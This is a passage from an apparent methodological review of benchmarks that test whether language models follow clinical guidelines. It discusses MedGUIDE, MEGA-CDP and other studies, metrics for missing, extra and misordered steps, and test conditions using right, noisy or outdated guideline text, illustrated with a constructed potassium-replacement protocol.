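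Hints are hard to remove. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) told the models that wrote vignettes for *MedGUIDE*, a benchmark of cancer questions, not to reveal or imply the answer, but both sample questions printed in the paper do so. One describes a man with relapsed leukemia and states that "the plan is to initiate arsenic trioxide for a total of six cycles" as consolidation therapy. It then asks for the next step in consolidation therapy, and the correct option is "Arsenic trioxide consolidation." The other asks whether to consider whole lung irradiation for a boy with bone cancer, and the correct option is to consider it. Test writers can check for such hints by deleting the facts that should decide the answer from each vignette and seeing whether models still choose the correct option much more often than chance.

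Clinicians should then check the cases, or at least a random sample. If they check 300 and find no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1% (as a rule of thumb, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number checked). Chen and colleagues had a language model and human reviewers check a sample of cases from 500 guidelines, and found problems in fewer than 1%. That figure may be optimistic. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed every question in a medication benchmark and initially agreed on whether a question was valid only 85.3% of the time. The team dropped any question that the experts could not settle by discussion.

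### Pairs that differ in one fact

The woman from the constructed example belongs on path 4:

> A 58-year-old woman in intensive care can take tablets. Her potassium this morning is 3.1 mEq/L and her kidney function is 65 mL/min. What should the nurse do next?

Changing only the 65 to 14 moves her to path 2. Both reference paths start by checking the potassium and then the kidneys. If the kidneys are healthy, the next steps are to order 60 mEq of potassium by mouth and a repeat test. If they are failing, the next steps are to withhold potassium and call the physician.

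A model that always answers "low potassium" with "give potassium" will be right about the first patient and wrong about the second. It scores 50% if the vignettes count separately, as does a model that always calls the physician. If a model earns credit only for getting both vignettes right, both of these models score zero. The pair score still has a chance level of 25%, which is what a model would get on average by picking between the two answers at random.

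A change to a test case has to be plausible and has to alter the correct answer. If the chart also lists a normal creatinine, a kidney function of 14 contradicts it, so the test writer must change both. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) asked models to make such changes and categorized their failures. In one successful example, changing a number in a heparin calculation from 50 to 100 raised the dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units. Another change, to a patient's demographics, was plausible but didn't alter the answer. *MedGuideX* catches this kind of failure automatically by running the guideline as a program on the original and changed facts and discarding pairs with the same outcome.

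The best evidence that paired questions expose models' habits comes from Hou and colleagues. They wrote 284 questions about fixed cases and 183 in which a changed fact, such as age or kidney function, determines whether a medication-safety rule applies. The 28 models they tested averaged 63.6% on the fixed cases and 45.1% on the changed-fact questions, and every model did worse on the changed-fact questions. On average, the models answered both questions correctly in only 20% of the 89 pairs, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in 48.3%.

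The fixed and paired sets contain different questions, so some of the 18.5-point drop may only mean that the paired ones are harder. The more telling result is that the models were right 57.7% of the time when a rule applied, but 37.1% of the time when the changed fact meant that it no longer applied. Gemma 3 12B, a small general model, scored 57.7% and 7.4%, so it had evidently learned the warnings but not when they stop applying.

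One rule is to reduce the dose of the painkiller tramadol in older adults whose kidney function is below 30 mL/min. In the question, a 73-year-old man has a kidney function of 52 mL/min, and no drug on the list needs a lower dose. The response from Lingshu-32B, a medical model, included the 52 and identified "None of the above" as correct. It then switched to tramadol on the grounds that the drug can accumulate when the kidneys are impaired. The changed fact appeared in 85.6% of wrong answers of this kind. A grader that looked only for a mention of kidney function would have given this response credit for checking it.

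### MedGUIDE

MedGUIDE follows the procedure above on a large scale. Li and colleagues took their decision trees from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), a group of US cancer centers. Two experts chose 17 common cancers, and the team excluded trees with loops or unclear endings, leaving 55 trees. A language model converted each tree into structured text and GPT-4o listed the paths, which people then reviewed. Fourteen models wrote patient cases to fit the paths. Each question asks for the next step in a patient's care, and the answer options are all the endings of that patient's tree.

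This produced 16,000 questions, too many to check by hand. Six annotators scored 500 of them from 1 to 5 on five clinical criteria, such as whether the patient was realistic and whether the vignette matched the path. Li and colleagues trained a model on these scores and used it to rate the other 15,500. Four language models rated all the questions on five general criteria, such as clarity and whether the options were distinct. The team kept the 7,747 questions that had an average score above 3 and no score of 2 or lower.

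The filter was weaker than it looks. The paper calls the six annotators medical experts, but its appendix lists one medical student and five people from biology, bioengineering and population health programs. None of the ten criteria covers whether the vignette gives away the answer, which may be why the samples described earlier passed.

Of the 25 models tested, GPT-4.1 did best, with 64.4% correct, followed by o1 with 62.4%. Models trained specifically for medicine did poorly (Meditron-7B got 17.0%), but the medical training may not be the cause, since most of these models were built on older general models. Newer models have improved only modestly. On a scale that gives more weight to questions with more options, GPT-4.1 scored 62.5% in 2025, and Bhatt and Zitnik reported 70.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol in October 2026 on a held-out part of the benchmark.

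Li and colleagues then added the correct tree to the input of 17 models, and 16 of them improved. GPT-4.1 rose from 64.4% to 77.5% and o4-mini from 60.8% to 78.3%. Much of the original difficulty therefore came from the models not knowing or recalling the guideline. Even with the tree, the best model missed more than a fifth of the questions.

Some of those misses are probably caused by flawed questions. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-8B, extract the patient's facts and a program follow the tree. Together they scored 96.3% for their conclusions on Chen and colleagues' cases but only 69.7% on MedGUIDE. The two benchmarks use different scoring, but Lu and colleagues explain the weak MedGUIDE result by saying that more than one option may still be valid after the program has followed the tree. Such a question can't show whether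 a model followed the guideline.

### Multiple choice, open answers and conversation

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score and need no grader model, but they show only the final choice. Because they list the possible actions, they also can't test whether a model would suggest calling the physician unprompted. Paired questions partly make up for these limits. Hou and colleagues used multiple choice and could still tell when a model had ignored a condition.

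Open-ended answers let evaluators give credit for individual steps. AMEGA (2024), an early benchmark of this kind, has 20 patient cases in 13 specialties. Each case has six to eight open-ended questions, 135 in all, and a grader model checks the answers against 1,337 scoring elements, weighted by importance. GPT-4 scored highest of the 17 models, with 41.9 out of 50, and a recent medical graduate scored 25.8.

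Those scores are now mainly of historical interest. The models are obsolete, and the cases have been public for two years, so newer models may have been trained on them. Later studies also used different graders. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* used GPT-4o, while Bhatt and Zitnik used GPT-5.4 and reported 19.1 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is less than half of GPT-4's score, probably because the new grader or set-up was much stricter, not because GPT-5.6 Sol follows guidelines less well. Scores from different studies therefore can't be compared.

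Of the three formats, only a conversation can show whether the model looks for the facts it needs. If a vignette includes the kidney result, part of the check is already done. In a conversation, the model has to ask for the result, and its questions show the order in which it makes its checks.

| Format | What it reveals about steps | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | The final decision, and with pairs, whether a condition affected it | The steps before the decision |
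| Open answer | The steps the model writes down | Whether it would have looked for facts that the vignette supplies |
| Conversation | Which facts it asks for, and in what order | Checks on facts it was given at the start |

Chen and colleagues gave 16 models the same cases both as complete vignettes and as conversations with a simulated patient, with the guideline in the input each time. All 16 reached the correct decision less often in conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 75.4% to 45.4% and GPT-5.4 from 63.1% to 23.7%. Some of GPT-5.4's drop was unrelated to medicine, because it completed only 75% of the conversations in the required format. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 99%, so its difficulty was almost entirely in asking for the right information and using it. Scores on complete vignettes therefore probably overstate how well a model will perform when it has to gather the facts itself.

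Some tests called conversations lack this advantage. In Tan and colleagues' adherence task, the model gives a single reply, so the task is closer to an open-answer question.

### Where construction fails

Ambiguous guideline text makes answer keys unreliable. Test authors usually leave the difficult parts out, as Li and colleagues did with loops and unclear endings, but the test then covers only the simpler guidelines. Loops are common in medicine. In the potassium protocol, the repeat test sends the nurse back to the first step the next morning. An author can keep this loop by treating each morning as a new case. For unclear wording, two clinicians can draw the tree separately. Where their trees differ, the author should accept both readings or drop the case.

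Even a clear guideline may allow more than one valid path, as with the order of the potassium and kidney checks. Bhatt and Zitnik call this path multiplicity. The answer key should list every acceptable path, or specify which steps have a fixed order and allow the rest in any order.

Another risk arises when the model that writes the cases belongs to the same family as a model being tested. It may describe patients and phrase steps in ways that other models in its family can easily match. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to produce the cases and reference paths and GPT-5.4 Mini as the grader, and GPT-5.4 was among the models tested. On the complete vignettes, GPT-5.4's steps matched the reference paths more closely than any other model's, but it ranked only 11th of 16 for correct decisions. GPT-5.4 may simply be good at setting out steps, but a shared style would produce the same pattern.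 Li and colleagues reduced this risk by using 14 models from several companies to write cases, although many of the 14 were also tested. A more direct check is to have clinicians or a model from a different family rewrite some of the cases and see whether the ranking changes.

Finally, published test questions end up in training data. This has already happened deliberately with MedGUIDE, when Bhatt and Zitnik trained models on one part of it and tested them on another. Training Qwen3-14B on the correct answers alone raised its weighted accuracy from 52.3% to 78.0%, well above GPT-5.6 Sol's 70.0%. Anyone choosing between the two by accuracy alone would have picked the model that scored lower on guideline adherence. Qwen3-14B's adherence score, which a grader model assigned, rose only from 47.2 to 53.1, compared with 67.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

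Test writers can protect a test from memorization by keeping some cases private and writing new ones for each round. This takes fairly little work once the decision tree exists, because they can write any number of new patients from the same five potassium paths. The new cases should include new pairs, because a model that has memorized the answer for a woman with a potassium of 3.1 will repeat it even when her kidneys are failing and the answer should change.

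## Scoring missing, extra and misordered steps

Once a test case has a reference path, an evaluator can compare that path with the steps in a model's output. The output may omit reference steps, include steps that don't belong, or have the right steps in the wrong order. Evaluators can count these errors separately or combine them into a single score. A single score makes it easy to rank models, but a dangerous reply and a harmless one can get the same score.

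### Matching the steps

The evaluator first has to decide which steps in the output match which steps in the reference path. Models word the same step in different ways, so "her kidneys are fine at 65" should match "check kidney function". Similar wording can also express a different decision. "Kidney function is 65 mL/min, so withhold potassium" names the right test but misapplies the limit, so it shouldn't get credit for the step.

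Chen and colleagues have a grader model compare each step in the reference path with each step in the output and rate each pair from 1 to 5. A 5 means the two steps cover the same decision points with the same logic. A 2 means the output's step touches on related matters but makes a different judgment. The grader rates each pair five times, and the researchers average the ratings and rescale them to run from 0 to 1.

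Some scores need a yes-or-no match, which requires a cutoff. To choose it, Chen and colleagues had people label the matches in outputs from seven models. A cutoff of 0.7 agreed well with the labels when GPT-5.4 Mini was the grader, and 0.9 did when Qwen3-8B was, so evaluators who change graders need to set the cutoff again. Any mistakes the grader makes in matching carry over into all the scores below.

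### Recall, precision and order

*Step recall* is the share of reference steps that the output contains. *Step precision* is the share of the output's steps that belong to the reference path.

- Recall = matched reference steps ÷ all reference steps
- Precision = matched output steps ÷ all output steps

For the woman with a potassium of 3.1, the constructed protocol has four steps: check the potassium, check kidney function, order the dose, and order a repeat test. A reply without the kidney check has a recall of 3/4 and a precision of 3/3. A reply with all four steps plus an irrelevant chest X-ray has a recall of 4/4 and a precision of 4/5. Each reference step should count as matched only once, or a reply that orders the dose twice would have perfect precision. Optional steps should not count toward recall or precision, so that including them doesn't affect a model's score.

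Ordinary accuracy doesn't work here because it counts true negatives, the steps a model rightly left out, and nobody can say how many of those there are. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (2026), which turns British guidelines into rules a computer can run, uses precision and recall for this reason.

A model could get full recall by suggesting every test it knows, or full precision by suggesting one obvious step. Some studies combine the two in an F1 score, their harmonic mean, but readers then can't tell which is low. Omissions seem to be the more common weakness. In *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (2025), nearly 90% of the reasoning steps that five models wrote were correct, but the models often left out critical steps.

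Order needs its own measure, because shuffling the steps changes neither recall nor precision. The simplest method is to list the pairs of steps in which one must come before the other, then calculate the share of pairs that the output violates. The potassium protocol has two such pairs, because both checks must come before the dose but can come in either order. A reply that puts the dose before the kidney check but after the other check violates one of the two pairs, a violation rate of 50%.

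The evaluator also needs a rule for pairs with a missing step. If the reply contains the dose but no kidney check, the pair should count as an order violation, because the check was required before the dose. If the reply contains the check but no dose, the pair should not count as a violation, because there is no dose for the check to precede, and the missing dose already lowers recall.

In *MedConsultBench*, Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a violation rate like this to score online consultations, but they base the ordered pairs on doctors' usual practice. They sorted doctors' questions from 35,792 real consultations into 100 types. One type must precede another if it came first in at least 80% of the consultations that contain both. This produces many order rules with little effort, and clinicians review the material. But some rules may be unnecessary, because doctors may usually ask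 about one symptom before another even when the reverse order would do no harm. The method would also miss a safety check that a quarter of doctors do too late.

In *DiagTrace*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report recall, precision and order side by side. They gave four models a patient's initial presentation and final diagnosis from a published case report. Each model then had 15 turns to request the findings that had led to the diagnosis. On the 225 cases that all four completed, a different model scored highest on each measure, so choosing among them depends on which kind of error matters most. Kimi K2.5 had the highest recall, 0.67, but the lowest score for order, 0.60. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest score for order, 0.69, with a recall of 0.58. GPT-4.1 mini had the lowest recall, 0.53, and the highest precision, 0.63, by a narrow margin.

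The order scores are the weakest part of the study, because the reference order is the order in which steps appear in the article. When two annotators checked two cases in full, both found discrepancies in that order. The recall scores depend on weights the researchers chose by judgment. Pathology counts four times as much as physical examination, which the models requested in only 25% to 42% of the cases where the report included it.

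Wang and colleagues also tested a baseline that used the same fixed list of requests for every patient. On 16 cases, GPT-4.1 mini recovered only 2 percentage points more of the findings than this baseline did in the same number of turns, while Kimi K2.5 recovered 21 points more. A model may therefore achieve reasonable recall just by asking every patient the usual questions.

### The Pathway Consistency Cost

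Chen and colleagues score missing, extra and misordered steps with one number, the Pathway Consistency Cost (PCC). They turn each rescaled rating into a distance by subtracting it from 1, so a perfect match has a distance of 0. They then align the two paths using dynamic time warping, a method for comparing sequences of different lengths.

Imagine a grid with a row for each reference step and a column for each step in the output. Each cell contains the distance between its two steps. An alignment is a route through the grid from the first step of both paths to the last step of both. At each move, the route advances by one step in the reference path, one step in the output, or one in each. It can't go backwards, and this is how order affects the score. It can't skip a row or column either, so every step has to pair with something. The algorithm finds the route with the smallest total distance,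 and the PCC is the average distance along it:

PCC = (1/K) × (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_K)

K is the number of pairs on the route, and each d is the distance between the two steps in a pair. Lower is better. Chen and colleagues report the PCC as a percentage.

In the potassium example, suppose that matching steps have a distance of 0 and all other pairs have a distance of 0.8.

- *The kidney check is missing.* The reference path's kidney check has to pair with a neighboring step, at a distance of 0.8. The other three steps match, so PCC = 0.8/4 = 0.20.
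- *The repeat test is missing.* It pairs with the dose at a distance of 0.8, and PCC = 0.8/4 = 0.20.
- *The reply includes an irrelevant extra step.* All four reference steps match, and the extra step adds a fifth pair at 0.8, so PCC = 0.8/5 = 0.16.

Leaving out the check that protects patients with failing kidneys carries the same penalty as leaving out a follow-up blood test, and only a slightly larger penalty than adding an unnecessary X-ray.

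The PCC also fails to separate dangerous changes of order from harmless ones. If the reply orders the dose before checking the kidneys, no route can match both of the swapped steps, and the smallest possible total is 1.6. If the reply checks the kidneys before the potassium, which is fine, the smallest total is also 1.6. (The PCC is then 0.40 or 0.32, because a route with four pairs and one with five have the same total, and the formula doesn't specify which to use.)

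The PCC does not penalize repetition, because one reference step can pair with several steps in the output. If the reply orders 60 mEq twice, the patient would get 120 mEq, but the PCC would still be 0, the score for a perfect reply, if the grader accepts both orders as matches.

| Reply | Recall | Precision | Order pairs broken | PCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four steps, in order | 4/4 | 4/4 | 0 of 2 | 0 |
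| No kidney check | 3/4 | 3/3 | 1 of 2 | 0.20 |
| No repeat test | 3/4 | 3/3 | 0 of 2 | 0.20 |
| Irrelevant extra step | 4/4 | 4/5 | 0 of 2 | 0.16 |
| Kidney check after the dose | 4/4 | 4/4 | 1 of 2 | 0.32 or 0.40 |
| Kidney check before the potassium check | 4/4 | 4/4 | 0 of 2 | 0.32 or 0.40 |
| Dose ordered twice | 4/4 | 4/5 | 0 of 2 | 0 |

Process mining, which compares recorded work with a prescribed process, has another kind of alignment that avoids some of these problems. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) describes how this alignment leaves a missing or inserted step unpaired and gives it a penalty. A second dose therefore counts as an insertion, and an evaluator can set a larger penalty for missing some steps than others. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the total penalty to the largest possible penalty.

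Suppose the penalty is 5 for a missing kidney check and 1 for any other missing or inserted step. A three-step reply gets the maximum penalty of 11 if all four reference steps are missing (8) and all three of its own steps are insertions (3). The reply without the kidney check scores 1 − 5/11 = 0.55, and the reply without the repeat test scores 1 − 1/11 = 0.91.

### What an average hides

Weights increase the penalty for omitting a critical step, but a model can still make up the lost points on other steps. Longer paths make this easier, even though they also have more steps to miss. With the distances used above, a missing safety check lowers the score by 0.20 on a four-step path but by only 0.04 on a 20-step path.

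Current models do make this kind of error. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) examined treatment plans that still departed from the recommendations after the model had received the relevant excerpt or the whole guideline. One group of plans had the right diagnosis and first-line treatment but lacked a secondary check, such as a safety screen before treatment. (A language model sorted the errors into groups, and no clinician checked the sorting.)

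*A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) reports results by the importance of each criterion. Clinicians wrote five difficult scenarios and 184 criteria for a good answer, weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro met 80% to 90% of the trivial criteria but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones. Their average scores, 0.37 to 0.47, do not show this difference.

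The contrast is weaker than it looks. Only ten criteria were trivial, and the models did about as badly on criteria of middling importance as on critical ones. The researchers also kept only scenarios on which the three models averaged below 0.60. A single obstetric scenario accounts for 33 of the 55 critical criteria that every model failed. Without it, all three models failed 22 of the remaining 70 critical criteria, or 31%, which is still high for leading models.

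Critical steps need their own pass-or-fail rule, so that credit for other steps can't offset a failure. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) reach the same conclusion in their review of existing scoring schemes, *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*. *GAPS* (2025), a benchmark for medical AI, uses a strict version of this rule, in which a single critical error sets the score to zero. Otherwise, the score is the total weight of the criteria that a reply meets, minus penalties for errors, as a share of the maximum.

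Giving a reply zero for one critical error makes the error hard to overlook, but the reply then scores the same as one that got everything wrong. Reporting critical errors separately from the ordinary scores is more informative. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026), by the same three researchers, does this with a flag for safety-critical errors. They have not yet tested the rubric.

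Capping a subscore can have a limited effect on the total score. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (2025) compares an anesthetist's brief with briefs from other specialists. If the anesthetist's brief lacks one major item, its subscore for critical items can't exceed 0.40, but that subscore makes up only 30% of the total. Unless the total is also capped, an otherwise perfect brief would still get 82 points out of 100.

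The rule must also cover omissions. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) records critical failures separately so that the average doesn't hide them, but its measure of medical safety covers only harmful statements and leaves omissions to the other measures. The safety measure would therefore not penalize a reply for leaving out the kidney check for the woman in the constructed example.

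Evaluators then have to decide which steps are critical. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of omissions in clinical notes, counts an error as critical if the next clinician would plausibly act differently because of it, or if it removes a safety net. By this test, both the kidney check and the repeat potassium test are critical, so a hospital that wants to treat them differently needs a finer severity scale. The hospital should also avoid adding too many steps. In the comparison of specialists' briefs, a minimal list of critical items made the briefs much more consistent.

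### MEGA-CDP

Chen and colleagues developed the PCC for their benchmark, MEGA-CDP, which covers 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines from 2020 to 2025. The guidelines yielded 42,353 reference paths, each with its own vignette. In the main test, they ran 16 models on 7,458 cases from 440 of the guidelines, always with the guideline in the input.

| Model | PCC, full vignette | Accuracy, full vignette | PCC, conversation | Accuracy, conversation |
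|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28.41% | 63.06% | 67.43% | 23.73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.42% | 75.38% | 55.92% | 45.40% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.23% | 75.81% | 63.66% | 26.64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.61% | 65.14% | 65.32% | 28.73% |
| Qwen3-30B, instruct version | 34.29% | 62.97% | 61.95% | 16.61% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 50.17% | 62.98% | 72.61% | 22.67% |
| Average of all 16 models | 40.4% | 65.4% | 67.3% | 24.9% |

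On full vignettes, GPT-5.4 had the best PCC but unimpressive accuracy. Qwen3-235B had the best accuracy (75.81%) but a slightly worse PCC than average (41.23%). Across the 16 models, the correlation between PCC and accuracy is only about −0.24, so a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how closely it follows the path.

The two versions of Qwen3-30B have nearly identical accuracy, but the PCC of the thinking version, which reasons at length before it answers, is 16 points worse. The thinking version may follow the path less closely, or it may do some of the checks in its reasoning and leave them out of the answer.

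A PCC of 28% is hard to interpret on its own, partly because the figure depends on the grader. GPT-5.4's PCC is 18.49% with Qwen3-8B as the grader and 62.88% with BERTScore, an automatic measure of text similarity. The models' ranking changes much less. Chen and colleagues also report a score that is easier to interpret, the share of reference steps that the output matches in the right order. GPT-5.4 scored 74% and Qwen3-235B scored 60%. GPT-5.4, which had the best PCC, therefore missed or misplaced about a quarter of the steps even with the guideline in its input.

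In conversation, accuracy fell by an average of 40.51 points across the 16 models, and the PCC rose by an average of 26.98. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the right decision after skipping some questions, asking unnecessary ones and reversing the order of others.

The increase in PCC is harder to interpret than the fall in accuracy. In conversation, the grader compares questions instead of written reasoning and uses different instructions, so the two PCC figures aren't strictly comparable. The setting is also artificial, because the patient can answer only yes or no, whereas a real chart would give the potassium level.

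The choice of score can also change the ranking. Baichuan-M3, a medical model, was 11th of 16 on PCC in conversation but first on the share of reference steps matched in order (53%). This would happen if it asked many extra questions, which raise the PCC but don't affect the share matched. A hospital worried about missed checks might well prefer Baichuan-M3 to the models ranked above it on PCC.

To check the PCC against human judgment, Chen and colleagues showed two people 200 pairs of paths from the conversations and asked which path in each pair was closer to the reference. The PCC matched their choices 90.0% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other. This is good evidence that the PCC measures closeness to a reference path. The two people did not judge which path was safer, so the study doesn't show that a lower PCC means safer care.

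The benchmark's main weakness is that each case has only one reference path. When a guideline requires several findings together, the tree-drawing instructions require a separate fork for each. This puts the findings in a fixed order even if the guideline doesn't specify one, and a model that checks them in a different order gets a worse PCC. Language models also wrote the cases and scored the outputs, so they may have favored models from their own family, as described earlier. Newer systems have since replaced the models that led the test, so the ranking now matters less than the disagreement between the two scores.

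### Rules on which step must come first

An evaluator can write separate rules, such as "check kidney function before ordering potassium", instead of a single reference path. Any sequence of steps that breaks none of the rules is then acceptable.

Grüger, Geyer and colleagues (2022), in *Declarative Guideline Conformance Checking of Clinical Treatments*, expressed part of the German melanoma guideline as rules, after earlier work had shown that modelling every acceptable course of treatment was almost impossible. They picked 39 recommendations at random, dropped five optional ones and nine for which the records lacked data, and wrote rules for the other 25. A rule applies only if something in the patient's record triggers it, and the score is the share of triggered rules that the treatment followed. In the records of five patients, treatment followed the rule in 26 of 47 checks.

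Such rules can be very simple. *Multiperspective Conformance Analysis of Central Venous Catheter Installation Procedure* (Bose, 2019) examined recordings of ten medical students learning to place a tube in a large vein. Its rules require a student to wash their hands before putting on sterile clothes, give the anesthetic exactly once, and check the flow after removing the guidewire. An "exactly once" rule would catch the double dose of potassium that the PCC misses.

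Bose also aligned each student's actions with the full protocol. One student had 19 deviations on the first attempt and 10 on the second. The 19 include washing hands twice and never positioning the patient, counted as the same kind of error. Bose chose the rules by intuition, though, and leaves clinicians to pick the important ones.

*Beyond Trajectory Similarity* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well similarity scores agree with rules for gastric bypass, an operation that makes a small stomach pouch and connects it to the small bowel. Two surgeons based the rules on the protocol behind an existing collection of 140 labeled operations. For each phase, the rules specify which steps are necessary, which others are acceptable, and which must come before others.

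In one phase, the surgeon tests the new connection for leaks by clamping the bowel, injecting dye and checking whether any escapes. If the surgeon injects the dye before clamping, it runs off down the bowel and the test is useless, even though the surgeon has taken every step.

The researchers put together 191 sequences of steps that follow all the rules and 199 that break at least one. They applied three common similarity scores, which compare a sequence with the standard one for its phase, and set the cutoff for acceptance at 0.7.

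| Similarity score | Valid sequences accepted | Invalid sequences accepted | Sequences with only order errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance (changes needed to turn one sequence into the other) | 18.8% | 10.1% | 12.7% |
| Jaccard index (overlap between the sequences) | 40.3% | 28.6% | 53.5% |
| Relative order (share of pairs in the same order) | 93.2% | 82.9% | 88.7% |

Each score accepted valid sequences only 9 to 12 percentage points more often than invalid ones. Edit distance rejected more than 80% of the valid variants. Relative order accepted nearly all of them, but it also accepted 88.7% of the sequences whose only fault was their order. This is probably because one reversed pair among many hardly changes the average. The Jaccard index accepted sequences with order errors more often than valid ones. Five of the six language models used as judges also missed most order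 errors.

The comparison has two limitations. First, the surgeons' rules define which sequences are valid, so the rules score perfectly by construction, and the result depends on the rules being right. The surgeons did limit themselves to constraints that follow directly from the protocol, and left out disputed preferences. Second, Li, Yuan and colleagues tried only one cutoff and did not test dynamic time warping. But the PCC also compares outputs with a single path, and in the potassium example it too gave a harmless change of order the same score as a dangerous one.

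The researchers then used the rules to score plans from models given surgical video. When the models were also given the current step, the best of them completed the phase without breaking a rule in 51.1% of cases. Adding a list of the steps in each phase raised Qwen2.5-VL 32B from 48.6% to 73.0%. Part of that gain is unsurprising, because the list includes some of the information the rules check.

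The drawback of rules is the work of writing them. Two surgeons covered one operation, and the steps came from a fixed list, so nobody had to match free text. Chen and colleagues covered 2,274 guidelines with an automated pipeline. For a hospital that wants to test a model on one protocol, however, the work is modest. For patients who can swallow and are due a dose, the constructed potassium protocol needs about four rules:

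1. Any order for potassium comes after a check of the potassium level and a check of kidney function.
2. The reply orders potassium exactly once.
3. The dose matches the potassium level.
4. The reply also orders a repeat test, before or after the dose.

These rules fail the replies that omit or delay the kidney check, give a double dose, or leave out the repeat test, and they pass the reply that checks the kidneys first. They also pass the reply with the extra chest X-ray, because no rule forbids it, so the evaluator still needs step precision to detect unnecessary tests.

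## Testing with right, noisy, wrong and outdated guideline text

Recall and order scores can show that a kidney check is missing from the model's answer, but not whether the search failed to retrieve it or the model received it and left it out. To find out, researchers choose the guideline text themselves and repeat the same patient case with different text.

The test needs a patient whose treatment depends on which text the model follows. Suppose the constructed potassium protocol has an earlier edition, since withdrawn, in which the kidney limit was 15 mL/min instead of 20. A patient with a potassium of 3.1 and a kidney function of 18 needs a call to the physician under the current edition but gets 60 mEq under the old one. The woman with a kidney function of 65 gets the same order under both editions, so we can't tell from her case which one the model followed.

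### The retrieval conditions

| Condition | Text in the model's input | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No text | The patient's chart only | What the model does from memory |
| Right passage | The current potassium protocol | Whether the model can apply the text |
| Right passage with distractors | The current protocol, mixed with the magnesium and phosphorus protocols | Whether the model can pick out the relevant text |
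| Wrong passage | The magnesium protocol only | Whether the model notices that the text doesn't cover the question |
| Outdated edition | The withdrawn potassium protocol | Whether the model follows superseded advice |
| Wrong region | A potassium protocol from another hospital or country | Whether the model follows advice meant for somewhere else |
| Full document or excerpt | All the hospital's electrolyte protocols, or only the potassium steps | Whether the length of the text causes errors |
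| Live search | Whatever the system finds | How the whole system performs |

Comparing scores between conditions is more informative than looking at any one score. The gain from no text to the right passage measures how much the guideline helps. Chen and colleagues always put the guideline in the input, so their scores can't show this gain. If there is no gain, the model may already know the guideline, or it may be ignoring the text. A model that gives the same answers even with an outdated edition is probably working from memory.

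Distractors make the test more realistic, because most systems return several passages, some irrelevant. Comparing the wrong-passage condition with the no-text condition shows whether irrelevant text does harm. A hospital's own protocol may not be in any model's training data, so when the model is given no text or the wrong passage, the best reply may be to ask for the protocol. A model that orders 60 mEq without the protocol is guessing, even if that dose is correct.

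Everything except the guideline text should stay the same across conditions, including the instructions and the grader. Models can answer differently from one run to the next, so a fair comparison needs several runs of each case. In the live-search condition, the system should log the passages it retrieves so that reviewers can check whether the right one was among them.

### Search errors and errors in using the text

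Researchers can combine the conditions in a simple formula. Let *r* be the share of cases in which the search finds the right text, *a*₁ the model's adherence when it has that text, and *a*₀ its adherence when it doesn't. Then:

Overall adherence = *r* × *a*₁ + (1 − *r*) × *a*₀

If the search finds the right text in 80% of cases, and the model follows the guideline in 90% of cases with that text and 60% without it, overall adherence is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84.

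| Repair | Overall adherence | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | |
| The search always finds the right text (*r* = 1) | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| The model always applies the right text (*a*₁ = 1) | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| The model does as well from memory as with the text (*a*₀ = 0.9) | 0.90 | 0.06 |

Perfecting the use of the text raises the total the most, even though the search fails in 20% of cases and the model misapplies the right text in only 10%. Failed searches lower the total less than they might because the model still gets 60% of those cases right from memory. One extra percentage point on *a*₁ raises the total by 0.8 points, while one extra point on *r* raises it by 0.3.

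The answer changes if the model follows the guideline less often when the search misses the right text. With *a*₀ at 0.3, as might happen with a local protocol, overall adherence is 0.78. A perfect search would then add 0.12, and perfect use of the text would still add 0.08. In general, a perfect search gains (1 − *r*)(*a*₁ − *a*₀) and perfect use gains *r*(1 − *a*₁). These formulas don't account for the money or effort each repair would take.

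It also depends on how *a*₀ and *a*₁ are measured. A failed search usually returns the wrong text rather than nothing, so researchers should measure *a*₀ with the text that failed searches actually return. If that text misleads the model, a test with no text will overestimate *a*₀. Researchers should measure *a*₁ with the right passage and the distractors that usually accompany it.

Another method is to trace each wrong answer to its cause by hand. In *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025) asked 85 questions about German guidelines on stroke and narrowed neck arteries. GPT-4o-mini answered 20.0% correctly without retrieval and 57.6% with it. One of the researchers reviewed the 50 wrong answers from four models that used retrieval. Retrieval caused 80% of the errors, the model's reasoning 16% and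 unclear questions 4%. Some retrieval failures came from confusing surgery on the artery with stenting, and others from tables that became unreadable when software extracted the text.

That result is a reason to fix the search first, at least in a system like this one. On a separate set of 384 questions, the search method in the main test found the right passage among its top five results for only 74.7%, compared with 82.0% for BM25, an older method that matches keywords. However, a language model wrote those questions from the passages and may have reused their wording, which would favor keyword matching. The models are also old by now, and the tracing covers only answers that the experts called wrong, not the larger number they called inaccurate.

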